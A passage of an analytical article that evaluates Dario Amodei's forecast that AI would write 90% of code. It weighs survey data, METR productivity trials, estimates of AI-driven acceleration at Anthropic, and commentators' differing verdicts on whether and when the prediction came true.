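The September range runs from DX's survey figure to just below Sonar's 42%, which included code that AI had only assisted. On the broad reading, the prediction would have come true only if people wrote no more than a tenth of the world's code, but DX's respondents thought they wrote more than three quarters of theirs. Poor memory and hidden AI code can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

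The estimate for March is more uncertain, because agents were spreading quickly and the heaviest users may have been producing much more code than everyone else. Even so, the top of the range is 40 points below 90%, and even further below the "essentially all" that Amodei had thought possible by then. The choice of measure matters most for mid-2026, when the share was around half if averaged over programmers but could have been 70% or more if counted in lines.

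The rise has been fast and seems to have accelerated. Google's share took about a year to go from 25% to 50%, then about half a year to reach 75%. DX's average more than doubled in two quarters. If it kept rising by 18 points a quarter, it would approach 90% by the end of 2026, though the remaining programmers may be slower to change because they work in languages or companies where agents are less common.

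None of the surveys covers the months since July. Willison quotes GitHub figures showing that monthly commits more than tripled in 2026, to 7.38 billion, with most of the increase in the second half of the year. If people made no more commits than before, AI must now be making at least two thirds of all commits. But agents may commit more often than people do, so their share of lines of code could be lower.

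## What does a 90% share of code say about productivity and jobs?

A 90% share of code is compatible with almost any effect on productivity and jobs. Programmers may write as much code as before while AI writes nine times as much, or they may write far less but all still be needed for design, testing and review. Direct evidence on productivity is more useful. In a trial in early 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

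### Amodei's five steps

In the February 2026 interview where he called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion", Amodei told Patel that people had mistaken his prediction for a forecast about jobs. Between 90% of the code and a 90% fall in demand for engineers, he placed three other stages:

1. AI writes 90% of the code.
2. AI writes 100% of the code.
3. AI does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computer clusters, testing features and writing memos.
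4. AI does 100% of the tasks that software engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei thought engineers could still have jobs at the fourth step, because they could take on new, higher-level work such as managing AI systems. He expected the fifth step too, but gave no date.

The first two steps differ so much in productivity, probably because someone who has to write the last tenth of the code must follow the work closely enough to step in, while someone who writes none of it can start several agents and do something else.

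His complaint about being misunderstood is partly fair. In March 2025 he listed work that programmers would keep after AI wrote 90% of the code, and said that their productivity would rise. He had therefore already made roughly the distinction between the first step and the third. Fortune and NDTV still presented the talk of AI-written code as a threat to programmers' jobs.

But Amodei's answer encouraged that reading. Mike Froman had asked him how AI would affect employment, and he responded with a percentage of code. In the same answer, he said that AI would eventually take over programmers' remaining tasks too. He gave dates only for the code, so listeners could easily apply them to jobs.

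### Why the share and the output come apart

One reader of Greenblatt's article objected that AI increases the total amount of code. If a team keeps writing 10,000 lines a month by hand while a coding agent adds 90,000 lines of tests and internal tools, AI writes 90% of the code. The programmers still have as much work as before, plus any checking they do of the agent's code.

A second team also starts at 10,000 lines a month, but hands 9,000 of them to the agent and writes 1,000. Its AI-written share is also 90%, but its people now write only a tenth of what they used to. Distinguishing the two teams requires knowing how much their total output grew. Multiplying the human share by the growth factor gives the amount people write compared with before. This is 10% × 10 = 100% for the first team, whose total grew tenfold, and 10% × 1 = 10% for the second, whose total stayed the same.

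Code that would not otherwise have been written can be very valuable. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic says it would not have happened without Claude. At the other extreme, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, describes colleagues generating code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

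The same problem affects attempts to convert code into hours of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would take an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, these estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of the contributors' working days, up from 2% (two days out of 101) a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less.

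Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. An engineer might spend two days of a five-day week on it. If AI writes 90% of the lines and saves 90% of that time, the week's work takes 3.2 days, a productivity gain of 56%. If the remaining 10% of the lines are hard and used to take half the coding time, AI saves only one day and the gain is 25%. Checking the AI's code would reduce the gain further. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code.

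Patel makes a related point with a comparison to compilers, which have written nearly all machine instructions for decades. That share barely changed while better languages and tools kept making programmers more productive, so it could not have measured those gains.

The comparison with compilers is limited because a compiler needs an exact program to translate, whereas a coding agent can start from a vague request and make many of the decisions itself. When AI writes 90% of the code, it may therefore have taken over some of the thinking as well as the typing, though the percentage doesn't show how much.

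### Trials and surveys of programmers

The best-known experiment was under way when Amodei made his forecast. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

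In this trial, AI slowed the work down and increased the amount of code. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the sample was small and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. According to Kwa, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without access to AI added more lines per task when they had access, probably between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many.

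That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, since both confidence intervals extend to tasks taking 9% longer.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were dropping out of the experiment. More developers were refusing to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason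 to work without AI.

In February 2026, Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, and he estimated the speed-up from AI at 15 to 20%. If he was right about both, the speed-up was modest even though AI was writing most of the code.

Programmers report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because people use AI for things that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, even though the project has little need for one.

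Even the lower figures may be too high. Few of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had judged their speed in the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

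### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024 "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity, not quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write.

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude much of the code that people write only because AI has made it easy to produce. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had found that developers overestimate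 how much AI helps them.

In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate the "researcher uplift" from the eightfold rise in code. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as if researchers did everything twice as fast. His simplest model assumes that research needs both code and other work, such as thinking and communicating, and that researchers used to spend half their time on each. If AI speeds up only the coding, the uplift is the square root of the increase in code, which is about 2.8 for an eightfold rise.

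That answer hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less of their time coding, perhaps 17%. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes them code about 23 times as fast. That leaves most of their week for other work, and the uplift is 2.75. If extra code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so a speed-up of about four times is enough to explain the eightfold rise, and the uplift is about 3.1.

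The quality of the code matters more. If AI mainly speeds up unimportant code, Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many, a rough central estimate from the 2025 trial, the real increase in code is only 4.4-fold and the uplift is around 2. Kwa concluded that the uplift was probably above 2, with 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

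Nate Rush, who helped run the 2025 trial, thought Kwa was inferring too much from one metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff were producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's square-root rule would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Anthropic could narrow this disagreement by checking samples of its code for padding, which outsiders can't do.

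### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

METR instead measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment, which METR published on 5 November. Over eleven weeks, METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Publicly, they relied on an Anthropic index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

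METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

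The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't fully check METR's reasoning.

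If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better methods and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which led Cotra to a very uncertain estimate of about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

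This is far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5, but that estimate was for the spring and covered only the effect of coding agents. By Kwa's square-root rule, the 45-fold rise in code reported for the third quarter would imply an uplift of almost 7, before any allowance for padding or useless code.

### From productivity to jobs

A rise in productivity reduces the number of engineers only if demand for software grows more slowly than productivity. Suppose AI makes every engineer at a company 2.5 times as productive. The company then needs only 40% of its engineers to produce as much software as before, but all of them to produce 2.5 times as much. Amodei's fifth step, a 90% fall in demand for engineers, would take a tenfold rise in productivity even if people wanted no more software than they do now.

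Anthropic is far from meeting that second condition. Its staff have come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and it was still hiring developers in February 2026. But if AI makes engineers' work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, as METR's survey respondents believed, a business with a short, fixed list of software to maintain could do the same work with half to about 70% of its engineers.

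## How did commentators score the prediction, and why did they disagree?

From January 2026 on, most commentators who graded the prediction called it wrong for code in general. Some thought it had largely come true at Anthropic, and the blogger John Gruber thought that by March it might well have come true everywhere. They disagreed partly about how much code AI was writing, but more often about whose code counted and how strictly to apply the deadline.

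### The verdicts of 2026

The Information and Futurism called the prediction a failure around its September 2025 deadline. Around the start of 2026, Jessica Taylor graded it "False in the relevant sense" in her yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*.

When a reader questioned why she rejected line counts, Taylor explained that she wanted to exclude code that a script can generate in bulk. She had in mind something much closer to the code merged at particular big technology companies, and she expected that AI had written less than 90% of that. The reader thought Amodei had probably meant "90% of economically useful code" and was probably wrong, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a fairly high figure.

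Taylor was willing to soften a grade when a forecast was only slightly late. Another forecaster had said that a model as good as OpenAI's o3, but small enough to run in 256 gigabytes of memory, was possible by the third quarter of 2025. She marked that "False, but close" because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in the fourth quarter. She did not soften Amodei's grade. At the time, there was no good evidence that AI's share of merged code had reached 90% even across Anthropic.

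On 27 January, Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, wrote that the prediction was "largely true" of Anthropic but "not accurate for code overall", since AI was writing about 20 to 40% of the code at most other businesses. His evidence for Anthropic was a single product, Cowork, which Claude had written almost entirely. He also misremembered the prediction as "up to 90%" within "six to nine months". That moves the deadline to December 2025, and taken literally, even a very small share would satisfy "up to 90%".

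Kahn thought Amodei had been largely accurate about when AI would gain certain abilities, but less accurate about its effects on the world. That distinction helps explain why commentators disagreed. By January 2026, Claude could write nearly all of a new app, but most businesses were not yet using AI that way.

Two small websites judged the prediction more harshly in March. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) treated it as a failed prediction that Amodei had later narrowed to Anthropic. AI Productivity concluded that the twelve-month claim had held up "Not well, by industry-wide numbers". It relied on much the same old figures from Google and Microsoft as ITPro had in the autumn, and treated Amodei's "may be" as a firm forecast.

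AI Productivity misdescribed Greenblatt's findings too. It said the share at Anthropic was closer to 90% than 50% if one counted any code where AI "was involved at all". Greenblatt had meant all useful code that AI wrote, including throwaway scripts.

On his blog, Daring Fireball, Gruber collects old claims that may have aged badly. He had put this prediction on his calendar for a year later, "suspecting it would make for a laugh". On 13 March 2026, he wrote that AI may well have been generating 90% of the lines of code written that day, and that the true figure was probably higher. He faulted Amodei's remark only for being "too facile", because it suggested that AI would simply write the code that people used to write. Gruber thought AI was mostly adding software that nobody would otherwise have written.

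Gruber offered no data. He guessed that people were writing about as much code as a year earlier and that AI might be generating ten times as much as they were, which would make AI's share 10 out of 11, or 91%. Total new code would also have grown roughly elevenfold in a year, but public commits on GitHub had only about doubled in the half-year to March 2026. He could still be right if agents write far more lines per commit, or if most of the new code never reaches a public repository.

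The most formal verdict comes from AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public forecasts about AI. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Amodei's prediction "Missed". The 4 September issue lists 11 forecasts, five of which are settled, and only one of those five came true. The site's entries set out a test for success, link to archived evidence and record whether two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, agreed when they checked the verdict blind. The entry on Amodei has a target date of 2025, which is more generous than his own deadline of 10 September that year.

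On 19 October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects later news related to the site's entries, linked the code prediction to a report that Anthropic was merging over 30,000 code changes a day in September 2026, compared with about 2,500 in May. These figures don't show who wrote the changes, but they make a high AI share very likely. If people had written as many changes by hand in September as people and AI together produced in May, their share would have been about 8%. That fits the figure of over 90% reported from Anthropic's stock market filing, but September 2026 was a full year after the deadline.

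### Greenblatt's score in bits

In an October 2025 article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tried to quantify how wrong the prediction was. He read Amodei as about 65% confident that it would come true within six months, while he himself had expected it to take nine to fifteen months. On that basis, he guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit of epistemic credit" if he had written down his own probabilities in advance.

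A bit is a unit for comparing forecasters. A forecaster gains one bit over another by giving twice as high a probability to what actually happened, and two bits by giving four times as high a probability.

A forecaster who gave the event a 65% chance of happening gave it a 35% chance of not happening. Greenblatt didn't publish his own number, but suppose a rival gave the event a 25% chance of happening, and so a 75% chance of not happening. When the deadline passes without it, the rival gains:

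log₂(0.75 / 0.35) = log₂(2.14) ≈ 1.1 bits

The rival also took a risk. If AI had reached 90% in time, they would have lost log₂(0.65 / 0.25), or about 1.4 bits.

To gain more than one bit on this yes-or-no question, Greenblatt must have given the event less than a 30% chance. He could not have gained much more, since even someone certain that Amodei would fail would have gained only 1.5 bits.

The result depends heavily on the 65% probability that Greenblatt attributed to Amodei. If "I think we'll be there" meant 80%, the same rival would beat him by 1.9 bits. The margin would be 2.9 bits at 90% and 0.6 bits at 50%.

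One bit is modest evidence. Someone who had trusted Amodei and the rival equally should now favour the rival by about two to one, and a few good forecasts from Amodei could reverse that.

The yes-or-no calculation also ignores how far off the forecast was. Amodei loses the same amount whether AI wrote 50% of the code at the deadline or 89%. For the same reason, reading his forecast broadly hardly changes the result. A rival who gave AI only a 5% chance of writing 90% of all professional code within six months would win 1.4 bits, not much more than 1.1.

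Greenblatt was imagining a fuller comparison, in which each person spreads their probability over many possible dates, so the score accounts for how late the event is. Suppose Amodei had given a 10% chance to the period from nine to fifteen months, and Greenblatt had given it 40%. If AI reached 90% in that period, Greenblatt would outscore Amodei by two bits. Nobody could calculate this score in October 2025, because AI had not yet reached 90% and Greenblatt had not published his probabilities in advance. His "little over 1 bit" is therefore a rough guess.

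### Disagreements about facts and about wording

The table lists the main verdicts, including the one Amodei gave on his own prediction in February 2026.

| Verdict from | When | Whose code | What counts | Date judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | October 2025 | Anthropic's | Merged lines | October 2025 | Wrong, but likely to come true within 9 to 15 months |
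| Taylor, *2025 in AI predictions* | Around January 2026 | Roughly, big technology companies' | Merged code | September 2025 | False |
| Kahn | January 2026 | Anthropic's, then everyone's | Not specified | January 2026 | Largely true of Anthropic, wrong overall |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Anthropic's and some customers' | Lines | Not specified | "That happened, at least at some places" |
| Intelligibberish | March 2026 | Everyone's | Not specified | The original deadline | Failed |
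| Gruber, Daring Fireball | March 2026 | Everyone's | All lines generated | 13 March 2026 | Probably right by then, but too simple |
| AI Productivity | March 2026 | The whole industry's | Shares reported by companies | March 2026 | Twelve-month claim held up badly |
| AI Forecast Ledger | By September 2026 | Code in general | Not specified | 2025 | Missed |

None of these commentators said that AI was writing 90% of all professional code by 10 September 2025. Even Amodei claimed success only at some places, and Gruber was describing a day six months after that date.

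A complete record of who wrote every line of code would settle some of the disputes. It would show whether Greenblatt or Amodei was right about Anthropic in autumn 2025, when Greenblatt put AI's share of merged lines at about half, and whether Gruber's guess about the world was close. These factual disputes have lasted because the necessary records are private or don't exist. As late as October 2026, EconoTimes noted that the surveys had not measured the share of code written by AI across the industry.

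Even perfect data would not settle other disputes. Kahn and Amodei disagreed about what would count as the prediction coming true. They described early 2026 in much the same way, with AI writing most of the code at Anthropic and much less at the average business. Amodei concluded that his prediction had come true at some places, while Kahn concluded that it was wrong about code overall.

Timing explains most of why Kahn and Greenblatt seem to disagree. Greenblatt was judging how things stood in October, and Kahn was judging late January, after better models had come out and Anthropic's staff relied on them more. Two days after Kahn's article, the company put the share of its code written by AI at 70 to 90%. "Largely true" fairly describes that range, but this doesn't show that the prediction was largely true at its deadline.

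Gruber and Taylor disagree most about which code to count. Gruber includes every app and library that exists only because of AI, and he considers this extra software the most important part of the story. Taylor wants to exclude lines that are easy to generate in bulk. If people wrote 1,000 lines of a company's main product, and AI wrote another 1,000 plus 18,000 lines of small personal apps, Gruber would put AI's share at 95%, while someone who counted only the main product would put it at 50%.

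### Did Amodei redefine the prediction?

The most serious accusation is that Amodei changed the prediction after it failed. Intelligibberish wrote that the prediction "quietly became 'at Anthropic' when the timeline expired", and saw a pattern of AI executives making aggressive forecasts and then changing what counts as success. It called such forecasts marketing, because each one generates headlines and drives investment.

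The timing fits the accusation. Amodei's original answer was about jobs in general and did not limit the prediction to Anthropic, but within weeks of the deadline he was defending it with figures from his own company. The narrower version also suited him because he could cite numbers that no outsider could check.

"Quietly" is unfair, though, because Amodei made the narrower claim on stage at a large conference, where he also said that some people thought the prediction was wrong. It is also uncertain whether he changed his meaning. He may have been thinking of Anthropic in March, even if few listeners would have understood him that way.

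Suppose the opposite had happened, and by September 2025 AI was writing 90% of the industry's code but only 60% of Anthropic's, because research code was harder to automate. Amodei would surely have claimed success, and few people would have objected that he had meant only Anthropic. If either result would have counted in his favour, he had two chances to be right. He could have avoided this problem by saying in March whose code he meant.

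Greenblatt's criticism is stronger because it doesn't depend on redefining the prediction. He judged it on the narrow reading, which favors Amodei, and still found the claim of success false.

Anthropic also expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In the Redwood Research article, Greenblatt worried that if this much larger forecast was wrong, the company would admit it late instead of revising the forecast during 2026. In January 2026, according to Kahn, Amodei wrote that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. That allows for a date as late as January 2028 but doesn't rule out early 2027, so it isn't clearly the revision Greenblatt wanted.

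Amodei benefits from seeming right. A reputation for accurate forecasts makes Anthropic's warnings more persuasive, and a claim that Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code advertises Claude. Kahn made a similar point about Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI, calling it as much a "novella-length marketing message" as a sincere call to action, though he did not think the marketing value made Amodei insincere.

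An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Ignoring AI executives because of their incentives would have made forecasts worse in this period. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

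Todd's finding seems to contradict Taylor's finding that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. But Taylor's review collects individual predictions that caught her attention, and she points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd relied heavily on surveys and panels, which also include people with more ordinary expectations.

Todd's result gives only limited support to Amodei's claim about Anthropic. Outsiders can check benchmark scores and, to some extent, revenue, but only Anthropic can count how much of its code Claude writes, so exaggeration would be harder to catch.

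### Does it matter that the forecast was only late?

Amodei's defenders can say that he was right about the direction and wrong only about the date. AI Forecast Ledger grades his code prediction "Missed", the same grade it gives Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. But acting on the two predictions would have had different results. The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, and following Hinton's advice would have made a shortage worse. Someone who prepared for AI to write most code would have prepared for the right change too early.

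Amodei earns little credit for the direction alone, however, because most of the executives who argued about the forecast in March 2025 also expected AI to write more code. They disagreed about how much and how soon. IBM's Arvind Krishna suggested 20 to 30%, which was far closer than Amodei's figure to the 22% that programmers reported in DX's survey at the end of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the survey average had risen to 52%, past Krishna's range and towards Amodei's figure.

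Todd says people would have "done pretty well" by assuming that whatever AI company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd wasn't judging the code prediction specifically, but the rule can be applied to it. Eighteen months after Amodei's talk was 10 September 2026. By then, Claude's attributed share of Anthropic's merged lines had probably just passed 90%, or was about to. The industry as a whole was very likely still below 90%. Even if DX's average had kept rising at its spring pace, it would have reached only 70 to 77% in the third quarter.

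"Late by months" is a reasonable description for Anthropic, where the delay was probably eight to twelve months on the strictest measure. Nobody yet knows how long the delay will be for the industry.

How much a delay matters depends on the decision. For a student choosing a four-year degree in March 2025, it would have made little difference whether Amodei's prediction came true in six months or eighteen. But the delay could have seriously harmed a company that cut its programming staff that summer because it expected AI to write nearly all code by September.

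Greenblatt also thinks specific predictions deserve credit even when they fail. He worried that his article might discourage executives from making them, and said he would go out of his way to praise company leaders who make meaningful short-term predictions. He wants them to make many predictions that outsiders can judge, and to admit when they are wrong. A vaguer statement, such as that AI would soon transform programming, would have spared Amodei this criticism but told his audience much less.

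Amodei specified only the percentage and the date, so Greenblatt had to choose a probability, a measure and a company before he could score the forecast. He would rather see predictions about which software tasks AI will be able to do on its own, or how much it will speed up Anthropic's engineers.

Forecasts about benchmarks can be much easier to score. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025, including the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from GitHub. The median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%, so the forecasters were about seven points too optimistic. But a benchmark only measures what AI can do on a fixed set of problems. Amodei was predicting how much people would use AI, which matters more to most of his audience but is much harder to measure.
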